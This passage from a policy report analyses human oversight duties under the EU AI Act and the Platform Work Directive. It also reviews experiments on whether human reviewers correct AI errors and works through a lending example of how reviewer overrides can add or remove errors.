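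A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is behind schedule in writing the standards. In October 2025 the two bodies allowed drafts to skip the usual formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. If the committee uses this procedure for human oversight, the standard could be published with a serious flaw that someone had already pointed out in the enquiry.

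VDE reported that the committee first planned to cover human oversight together with logging and transparency. The committee later gave oversight its own document. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

The draft's table of contents lists clauses on several problems that Article 14 leaves out, including the time available to react, cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overloaded overseers. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. At the bank, these could mean rereading a sample of old refusals, sending unusual applications to an officer, and watching the refusal rates. Other clauses set conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and limit the residual risk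 in such cases. These clauses might discourage the software company from moving all its safeguards into the manual.

The draft also separates awareness of automation bias from "testing for automation bias". If the final version requires such tests, it will go further than Article 14, because the provider will have to find out whether people over-rely on its system rather than only warn that they might. For biometric identification, the draft includes mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other and technical barriers against using an unreviewed match.

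However, DIN describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may lead to better screens and manuals, but it will give a bank that buys its model little guidance on how many officers to hire.

Official guidelines could help with that. The Commission already had to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the 2026 amendments extend this requirement to the deployer's duties in Article 26, without a deadline. The draft guidelines described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* cover transparency and the classification of high-risk systems.

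In the meantime, companies can use the *Human oversight guideline*, a practical guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA). ISO/IEC's international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. Neither gives a company the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

### The omnibus law of July 2026

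The delays also led the EU to postpone key deadlines in the Act itself. It published an amending law, usually called the AI omnibus, on 24 July 2026, and the law came into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In the preamble, the EU explains that standards and national authorities were not ready and that keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs too much.

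The duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The omnibus changed some of the rules around Articles 14 and 26, but not the articles themselves. A few of these changes affect oversight.

The most important one for the bank concerns the exemption for systems on the market before the start date. According to the omnibus's preamble, the exemption now covers every unit of the same type and model. So if the software company sells one copy of its credit model in November 2027, it can keep selling that model to other banks for years without giving their officers any of the five abilities. The company loses the exemption if it changes the design significantly, which gives it a reason to postpone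 improvements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For AI in some regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements of the Act, including Article 14, if the product's own safety law offers equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. These limits must not reduce overall protection, but it will be hard to judge whether two oversight rules are equivalent until someone defines how effective each must be.

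Machinery has moved almost entirely out of the Act. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect Article 14 and a few other provisions, but they don't have to reflect Article 26. Factory robots will therefore have to allow effective oversight, but any duty on the factory to assign a competent overseer would have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

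The omnibus also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it, but now they only have to take measures to support it. The change should have little effect on the loan officer, because Article 26 still requires anyone who oversees a high-risk system to be competent and trained.

### Military systems

None of these duties covers weapons. Article 2(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

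The exclusion depends on what people use a system for. Article 14 doesn't apply when an army uses software to recognise vehicles in drone footage. The Act does apply if the police later use the same software, and if their use is high-risk, someone must be able to oversee it effectively.

EU law therefore requires effective human oversight of credit scoring but not of autonomous weapons. The member states can still agree to a rule for weapons under the CCW, and several have been trying to. But EU lawmakers never had to work out what effective oversight would mean for a weapon that acts in seconds or that nobody can call back.

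### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted a second oversight duty in 2024, for companies like Uber that organise work through an app. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* gives member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. Its rules on automated management cover self-employed people as well as employees, and it is stricter than the AI Act in several ways.

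The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have sufficient staff to oversee automated systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions. These staff need competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. The AI Act requires similar qualities but doesn't specify how many people a deployer needs. "Sufficient" is vague, but a labour inspector could use it against a platform that has two employees overseeing 50,000 couriers.

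The Directive also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. An employee of a delivery platform who is punished for reinstating too many suspended couriers could rely on this right. The protection is useful because overseers who risk losing their jobs by reinstating a stranger's account will often leave it suspended. The AI Act has no such rule, though a loan officer whose bank punishes her for overriding too many refusals can argue that she lacks the necessary authority or support.

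At least every two years, a platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions together with the workers' representatives. If it finds violations of workers' rights or a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps to avoid such decisions in future, and change or stop the system if appropriate. This evaluation comes closer to measuring whether oversight works than anything in Article 14, because it is based on what happened to people. The platform carries out the evaluation itself but must send the results to the workers' representatives, who have reasons to look for problems.

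Workers also have a right to a written or oral explanation of automated decisions, and to a review. These rights apply whether the system made the decision or only supported it, so a platform can't avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer, as a bank can try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If a decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. These deadlines are poorly matched, because a worker who requests a review on the tenth day after a decision may get an answer only after the correction deadline has passed.

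The Directive also says that a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This rule is stronger than Article 14 or Article 22 because it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Under the Directive's wording, a person would have to decide even on brief blocks like those Uber's software imposed on drivers under suspicion.

But the Directive does not specify when a human counts as having "taken" a decision. A platform could still employ someone to confirm 300 suspensions a day, and courts would have to decide whether she or the software took them. National courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Suspended couriers could then learn how long the reviewer spent on each case and how often she disagreed with the software. Data protection authorities can also impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20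 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

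## 2019 to 2026: studies of whether human reviewers correct machines

The AI Act assumes that a person with the right powers and training will notice a system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by comparing the decisions people make with a system's advice to the decisions they make without it, and to the system's own decisions. The comparison with the system's own decisions matters more for oversight, because people can decide better with the advice than without it and still do worse than the system alone.

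### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large online experiment of this kind, with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. The study comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

In February 2023, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. They also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and could repay any amount they liked. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and a "fair" model left out the last two. The generic model favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

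That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no model, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose did well.

The reviewers seldom followed either model, and they followed both equally often. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have got the same result by following the model on one pair in ten and choosing at random on the rest.

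| Average result | No model | Generic model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Lending: units repaid if they had followed the model | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved if they had followed the model | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without a model, the professionals chose no better than chance, and having one did not improve their results. They clearly did not improve on the models' choices, though the models' lead may be somewhat inflated because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and had no separate test set.

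They did not stop the discrimination either. They tended to favour women and Germans without a model, and chose Italians less often with the generic model. The team's two publications differ about gender. In its main analysis, the 2025 report finds that the generic model reduced the existing bias against men and produced a bias against women among male professionals. A shorter peer-reviewed paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports a bias against women overall. In both, the generic model shifted choices towards the people it favoured. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared, but German professionals still preferred Germans.

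In the shorter paper, Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is a problem for judging oversight by how often people disagree with the machine. A bank whose staff rejected 45% of even the strongest recommendations might correctly conclude that they were exercising independent judgement, but it would have done better if they had followed those recommendations.

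Asking staff would reveal little about how much they follow a model or whether it is fair. Professionals who said they relied on the model were no more likely to follow it, and users of the generic model rated it as fair as users of the fair model rated theirs. In follow-up interviews, the 13 participants mostly saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

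The researchers deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals could also see, and the professionals knew nothing relevant that the models didn't. The experiment therefore tested whether people can resist a model's bias and weigh the same facts better, but not whether they can add missing facts. This limit is important because a loan officer is most useful when she knows something the model doesn't, such as that the bank caused a missed payment.

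### Reviewing language models and agents

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an American experiment, found people much more willing to follow a biased system. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, with or without help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

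The two results may differ because the experiments were designed differently. Wilson and colleagues used candidates with similar qualifications, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. The European professionals had been warned about the generic model, and they were judging applicants who differed in ways the professionals already had opinions about. In both experiments, though, biased recommendations influenced people who were free to reject them.

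Studies of AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, mostly involve fewer people but look more closely at how those people check the agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a defect that automatic checks caught, or contained a defect that they missed. Every participant worked under all three conditions, and the researchers recorded where participants looked and what they clicked.

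Participants readily found defects that caused a visible failure but often missed those that did not, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. A log of their activity would have shown them reviewing the code, but some of those who missed a defect ran generic checks that could not have revealed it, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said she stopped checking once she knew the system was "doing a good job". That is a reasonable way to save time, but it means people check least when errors are rare. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Loan officers seldom get such a signal, because it is hard to tell which applicants were wrongly refused.

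Better interfaces may not be enough to help reviewers correct machines. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In the first, employees of a large technology company used the agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. The agent showed its plan, actions and screenshots, but participants found this record long and repetitive.

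The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, people found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than users of the old interface, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, so all three figures are uncertain. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because a provider could easily mistake it for evidence that its interface supports good oversight.

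People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, which is a problem for proposals to supervise agents more closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must assess an agent's work while it is running, because checking its final output doesn't reliably reveal its errors and no test before release can cover everything it might do. But according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a record detailed enough to show the errors is too long to read comfortably, and a summary can hide them.

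### Experiments from 2019 to 2024

Other experiments suggest that people neither always defer to machines nor always distrust them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. A bank that buys a model because it outperforms loan officers is in the second situation.

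Michael Horowitz, who had co-written one of the early standards for human control of weapons, and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If training has the same effect as existing knowledge, a short course could make overseers trust AI more without making them more critical of it. But the study only compared people who already differed in knowledge, and its participants were members of the public, not soldiers.

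In a 2023 study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% when the suggestion was wrong. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also cited by the EDPS, incorrect advice on antidepressants was particularly harmful when it came with a simple explanation.

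Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested in the Netherlands for automation bias and for "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In two experiments with citizens, participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. Participants in the second experiment did show selective adherence, but it was just as strong with human advice.

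The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and also found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. If they are right, the effect might fade as people forget the scandal. Officials may also differ from citizens in other ways. And since the study measured automation bias by comparing trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, participants could have trusted both too much without showing it.

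The researchers Ben Green and Yiling Chen had raised many of these problems in 2019 in *Disparate Interactions*. In their study, online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Some workers also saw a statistical risk model's prediction, but they still did worse than the model alone. They also responded to the prediction differently depending on the defendant's race, tending to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

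In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then added loan applications and varied how and when people saw the model's prediction. Some variations improved people's predictions, but under all of them people failed to judge how accurate they or the model were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. An overseer needs these skills to catch a model's mistakes. The participants were not judges or bankers, so experienced professionals might have done better.

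### Reviewers at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticises most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial tasks with indirect measures. Data from real offices would be more convincing, but organisations rarely publish it, and they usually record only how often staff disagree with the machine.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to a 2015 study by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

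The clerks' low rate of changes doesn't prove that the categories were wrong. But if the algorithm had misplaced five people in every 100, more than four-fifths of those mistakes would have remained even if every change by a clerk had been correct.

The clerks' working conditions also make it hard to treat their agreement as approval. The EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change a category. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Austria's data protection authority had similar worries about the Austrian jobseeker system.

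In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. To tell how often the officers were right to follow it, the auditors would have needed to know what later happened to the women. Even those outcomes would be hard to interpret, because police protection may have prevented the violence that the system predicted.

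### Green's argument against oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some call for the human's part to be meaningful. He argued that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't.

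He thought such policies can therefore do harm. A government may hesitate to use an algorithm that is inaccurate or discriminatory. If the law requires an official to review each result, the algorithm looks safer and the government can adopt it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the government and the software company can blame the official, even though they chose the algorithm and set her working conditions. The EDPS cites a similar idea from Madeleine Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame for an accident the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact.

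Green proposed that before using the algorithm, the agency should have to show that one is appropriate for the decision and provide empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, before sorting anyone, Poland's employment service would have had to test whether clerks could recognise a wrong category. It would probably also have had to explain how it would handle managers who forbade changes.

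Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. People in many of these experiments had no special training, no feedback and no information beyond what the model had, so their poor results don't show that a well-supported overseer would fail. The results are still a reason not to assume that such an overseer would succeed, which is all his proposal requires.

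### Replies to Green

Some later researchers adopted his demand for evidence. In a policy brief on the AI Act for ZEW, a German economic research institute, Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight, including whether feedback improves it. Under this proposal, nobody should rely on human oversight if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

It is less clear what such a test should measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that people often disagree about the correct decision. In hiring, for example, the company that built a system and the employer that uses it may define fairness differently. If the overseer rejects a recommendation that is fair by one standard and unfair by the other, nobody can count that as an error without first choosing a standard. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that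 automation bias affected a decision. Green's proposal has the same difficulty, although public review would at least make the agency state which standard it had chosen.

Another reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists several other roles, including treating the applicant with dignity, justifying the decision, taking responsibility for it, and slowing the process down. A loan officer who corrects no errors might still do some of this. The argument is fair for the GDPR, whose drafters partly had dignity and participation in mind, but weaker for the AI Act, under which oversight is supposed to reduce risks. If legislators require a loan officer for the sake of dignity, they shouldn't also count on her to make a faulty model safe.

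Johann Laux, another legal scholar, accepts that overseers may be biased or incompetent and would design institutions on that assumption. The EDPS summarises his proposal, "institutionalised distrust", as requiring organisations to justify their systems and publish the results of testing their human oversight. Overseers would rotate, several people would take part in decisions, and those affected could go to court. The proposal is close to Green's plan, but Laux considers human overseers worth improving and puts less weight on advance approval.

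Neither Green nor his critics fully address what an organisation might do when its oversight fails the test. Green wants it to give up the algorithm, or at least to justify using it without that safeguard, but a bank could instead keep the algorithm and remove the loan officer. Based on the figures from the Joint Research Centre's lending experiment, the bank would then collect more repayments, but if it used the generic model, it would also apply that model's bias in favour of men and Germans to every applicant.

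### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues asked what an overseer needs to succeed. They started from the idea that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, which is also its purpose under Article 14, and then set out the conditions that the EDPS later borrowed.

Two of them are sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, and suitable access to knowledge about the situation. The loan officer meets both if she can stop or reverse a refusal, has the applicant's file, and knows that the model misjudges people with seasonal incomes.

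The third condition is self-control, meaning the officer's command of her own actions. If she has read 200 files since the morning, she may have all the power and information she needs but be too tired to use them. The fourth condition is that she must have fitting intentions. If she wants above all to please a manager who dislikes overrides, the other three conditions won't help the applicant much.

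Sterz and colleagues argue that meeting the first three conditions together makes an overseer morally responsible for the outcome. On their account, then, an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This resembles the Delft philosophers' account of meaningful human control, which they also based on a theory of responsibility. But on the Delft account a person with bad aims can still have control, whereas Sterz and colleagues would not count her as an effective overseer.

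The conditions explain different kinds of failure. The Polish clerks lacked causal power wherever their managers had banned changes. In 2018, the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car in Arizona was watching a television programme on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian, which was at least partly a failure of self-control. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from welfare recipients, the EDPS thinks staff in theory had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but that managers had directed them to process as many as possible. It treats this as a failure of intentions.

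Access to knowledge is harder to judge in advance. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could read and test all of the agent's code, yet they often missed its silent defects. If we can tell whether access is "suitable" only by seeing whether people catch the errors, then requiring suitable access doesn't replace testing them.

### How the EDPS uses the conditions

In its September 2025 report, the EDPS replaced the condition of self-control with the "agency" to override the system, citing Green. It argues that operators can exercise agency only if they don't fear consequences for overriding. This addresses the Polish clerks' problem well, but the new condition overlaps with the one requiring the system to provide a means to override, and the list no longer includes the operator's own tiredness or distraction. The EDPS covers tiredness and distraction elsewhere,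 for example by recommending that organisations avoid overloading their operators.

The EDPS also sets out what organisations should do to meet the conditions, because it does not want individual operators to bear sole responsibility for them. Employers should give operators enough time, stable contracts and training that includes examples of the system's failures. Research suggests that such training can reduce automation bias. This fits the Robodebt case, where better intentions among staff would not have been enough without different targets.

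The EDPS's definitions of "meaningful" and "effective" oversight differ slightly, but the difference can matter because only the definition of "effective" mentions preventing harm and promoting fairness. The loan officer who reduced a model's errors from 60 to 50 per 1,000 applications could count as meaningfully involved, since the decisions became more accurate on average. But if the mistakes she introduced mostly affected people with foreign names, her oversight would be hard to call effective.

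Using either definition requires evidence about outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, recommends that an organisation first write down what a task is for, what could go wrong and which outcomes matter. In its example of a system that scores video interviews, the risk is unfair discrimination, and the outcomes are how long hiring takes and how well the person hired performs. An employer could record both outcomes and learn nothing about the risk, because neither concerns the applicants it rejected.

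The EDPS wants external auditors to examine how far operators depend on a system's output, and to consider whether operators should record their own judgement before they see it. At the bank, recording the officer's judgement first would show when the score changed her mind, which her overrides alone can't do. It would take longer, though, because she would have to judge every file unaided first.

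Another of its examples is airport screening, where software adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she noticed them. This keeps her attentive and measures how much she misses. Planted errors would test a loan officer in the same way, but only on kinds of mistake the bank already knows about, so they would be of little use against a form of discrimination that nobody at the bank has recognised.

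## Can meaningful control serve as a test of effective oversight?

The AI Act requires effective oversight but gives companies no measure of it. Lawyers and diplomats have spent years working out what makes human control "meaningful", and their tests might also serve as tests of effectiveness. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Whether the tests work for the AI Act depends on what each standard is for.

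### A threshold, a limit and a duty

In data protection law, meaningful involvement determines whether a rule applies. In the weapons debate, meaningful control limits how much force a state may delegate to a machine. Under the AI Act, oversight is a duty to reduce risk for as long as the bank uses the model.

| | Data protection | Weapons | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the standard settles | Whether the restrictions on automated decisions apply | Which uses of force a state may leave to a machine | Whether people can reduce the risks that remain |
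| Unit of assessment | One decision about one person | One attack or mission | A system over its whole period of use |
| If the human falls short | The bank needs an exception and has to provide safeguards | The army should not use the weapon in that way | The provider or the bank has to improve the oversight and may pay a fine |

The test for whether Article 22 applies has to give a yes or no answer, preferably before the bank sends its decision, because the applicant's rights depend on it. If the answer depended on error rates, a bank could be outside Article 22 in May and inside it in June because its loan officer made more mistakes, and nobody would know until someone counted the errors. Data protection authorities therefore had a good reason to look at a reviewer's powers and conduct instead. That reason is much weaker for the AI Act, because a bank can still use error rates measured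 after its decisions to improve its oversight.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. A human in the loop must act before any decision is issued, while a human on the loop can redirect a system that runs by default. They argue that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who is prepared and able to step in. An officer who has to click "approve" on every loan is in the loop, but she isn't overseeing the system if she never uses her judgement.

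This contrast is useful but slightly overstated. The Working Party's guidelines require actual influence on the result, so an officer who approves everything fails the data protection test too. Article 14 also sets a precondition, since nobody may act on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it.

However, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that, after the SCHUFA judgment, an organisation can comply with the AI Act's rules on automation bias and competent overseers and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

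### Two officers with the same powers

Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. Two officers, Marta and Julia, each review all 1,000. They have the same training, see the same files and may change any result. Each overturns 80 decisions.

| | Model alone | Marta | Julia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | – | 60 | 20 |
| Sound results spoiled | – | 20 | 60 |
| Errors left | 100 | 60 | 140 |
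| Share of overrides that were right | – | 75% | 25% |

A regulator who read the bank's procedures would find that both officers have authority, training and all the relevant data. Both have an override rate of 8%. But Marta removes 40 errors and Julia adds 40, so the applicants would have been better off without Julia's review.

Julia does better than chance. Someone who overturned 80 results at random would correct about 8 errors and spoil about 72 sound results, and Julia finds two and a half times as many errors. She still does harm because nine out of ten results were right to begin with.

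An officer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. Let E be the number of errors the model makes, O the number of overrides, and C the number of overrides that correct an error. The remaining overrides, O − C, each turn a correct result into an error. The number of errors left is E − C + (O − C), or E + O − 2C, which is smaller than E only if C is more than half of O. If the model errs in 10% of cases, overrides chosen at random would be right 10% of the time, so hers must be right more than five times as often. With a better model that errs in 2% of cases, they must be right more than 25 times as often as random ones. This may be one reason people in experiments tended to add less when the AI was better than they were.

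The calculation counts all errors equally. A wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant, while a bad loan hurts the bank and sometimes the borrower, so a bank should also count the two kinds of error separately.

To tell Marta and Julia apart, the bank must find out how many of their overrides were right. It could ask experienced colleagues to review the files for 20 of each officer's overrides without knowing what she or the model decided. They should agree with about 15 of Marta's overrides and 5 of Julia's, a gap that chance would rarely produce. At 15 minutes a file, this takes five hours per officer.

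The errors they missed are harder to compare. Marta leaves 40 errors among the 920 results she confirms, and Julia leaves 80. A sample of 100 confirmed files would contain about four errors for Marta and nine for Julia, and chance could easily hide that difference. Planting errors is more efficient because the bank knows where they are.

The colleagues who reread the files may also share the officers' prejudices. As a check, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay. That costs money, but it is one of the few ways to learn whether the refusals were right.

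Total errors don't show who bears them, either. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the model errs in 10% of cases in both groups, making 20 errors for the minority and 80 for everyone else. Marta corrects 2 of the minority's errors and 58 of the others, but 16 of the 20 correct results she changes to wrong ones are for minority applicants. Her total is still 60 errors, but the minority's error rate rises from 10% to 17%, while the majority's falls from 10% to about 3%.

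Marta couldn't notice this by looking at one file at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives group fairness as an example of something overseers monitor across many decisions, often over days or weeks. The bank would also need to know which applicants belong to the minority, and it may not record that.

The bank should also measure minutes per file, which can help explain the results, though they don't show which officer is right. If Julia spends 12 minutes on each file in the morning and two in the late afternoon, and most of the results she spoiled are from the afternoon, the bank should give her fewer files. If she spends 12 minutes all day, more time probably won't help, and she may need different training or information.

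### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override the ones they should. Checklists are cheap but can miss failures, while experiments take expertise and money, and their results may not apply in other settings.

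They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. This would fail in the invented bank, because Julia would pass every item, so the result would be clear and nobody would order the experiment. A bank should therefore routinely test some of its officers' decisions, even when the checklist raises no doubts.

Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that companies think up afterwards. If a bank has to choose its measures before it sees the results, it can't pick the ones that make it look best. In Marta's case, the bank might otherwise report the fall in total errors and leave out the minority.

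### Which elements carry over

The older tests are still useful, because Marta could not have corrected 60 errors without authority, competence, information and time. Most of their elements carry over to the AI Act as preconditions for effective oversight, but some need changing.

Authority needs the least change, and Article 26 already mentions it. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer's options must be real, and they call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option". But an officer can use authority to make results worse as easily as to correct them. The bank might do better if Julia could grant a loan the model refused but needed a colleague's agreement to refuse one the model would grant. This would protect applicants from some of her mistakes, but it would make her involvement less meaningful under the Working Party's criteria, because she could change fewer decisions by herself.

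Reviewers have to be competent at catching this model's errors, which is a different skill from lending. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of the humans they rely on. She wants organisations to set performance standards for reviewers and continuously assess whether their control works. She also wants criteria for their moral character. A bank would struggle to assess character fairly, but it could apply a performance standard to Marta and Julia immediately.

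The information requirement carries over, but the officer must also be able to form a view that doesn't come from the model. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care and has gradually learnt from its predictions which patients are in danger. She can override the system, but her judgement of risk has come to match its predictions. A loan officer who has seen 20,000 scores may be in a similar position. She could read every file in full, as data protection law expects, and still miss the model's consistent errors.

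The weapons debate is more useful on timing than data protection law, because commanders have to judge while their information is still accurate and before the harm occurs. Baum and Laux likewise focus on whether a person can step in before an output takes effect, rather than how many seconds pass. If the bank holds its refusal letters until six in the evening, the head of lending can check the day's figures at five and stop a bad batch. The same check would help only future applicants if the letters went out immediately.

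A traceable responsible person matters because error rates don't show who should answer for the errors that remain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies tracking and tracing to an Indian ration shop that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system didn't respond to India's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when the shop denied someone food. The AI Act requires the bank to assign oversight to competent people, but it doesn't require that someone who understands the model's limits also accept responsibility for its results.

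Such a rule could make Julia the scapegoat for a bank that never checked her overrides. Chiodo and colleagues, in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, warn against this kind of scapegoating and want the law to assign responsibility according to how each human-machine setup works. Here, much of the responsibility would fall on whoever decided that Julia's overrides needed no checking.

Article 22 has no equivalent of the last element, limits on what a system may do unattended. The weapons drafts limited the types of target, area and duration, and earlier versions also limited the number of strikes. A bank can adapt these limits fairly directly. It might let its model decide alone only on loans up to €2,000 for people with at least a year of records, and only until it has refused 50 people, after which someone has to look at the pattern of refusals. These limits work even if the officer is tired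 or biased.

How strict human control should be depends on the use. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a uniform level of control over all autonomous weapons, because milder forms might be enough for some defensive weapons and for other weapons used in very limited environments. They also criticise the Dutch approach for leaving weapons unrestrained after deployment, especially among civilians. Article 14's proportionality rule also allows the level of control to vary.

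### When an automatic stop does better

Julia exercised judgement and added errors. An automatic safeguard can do the opposite and reduce harm even though nobody exercises judgement at the time.

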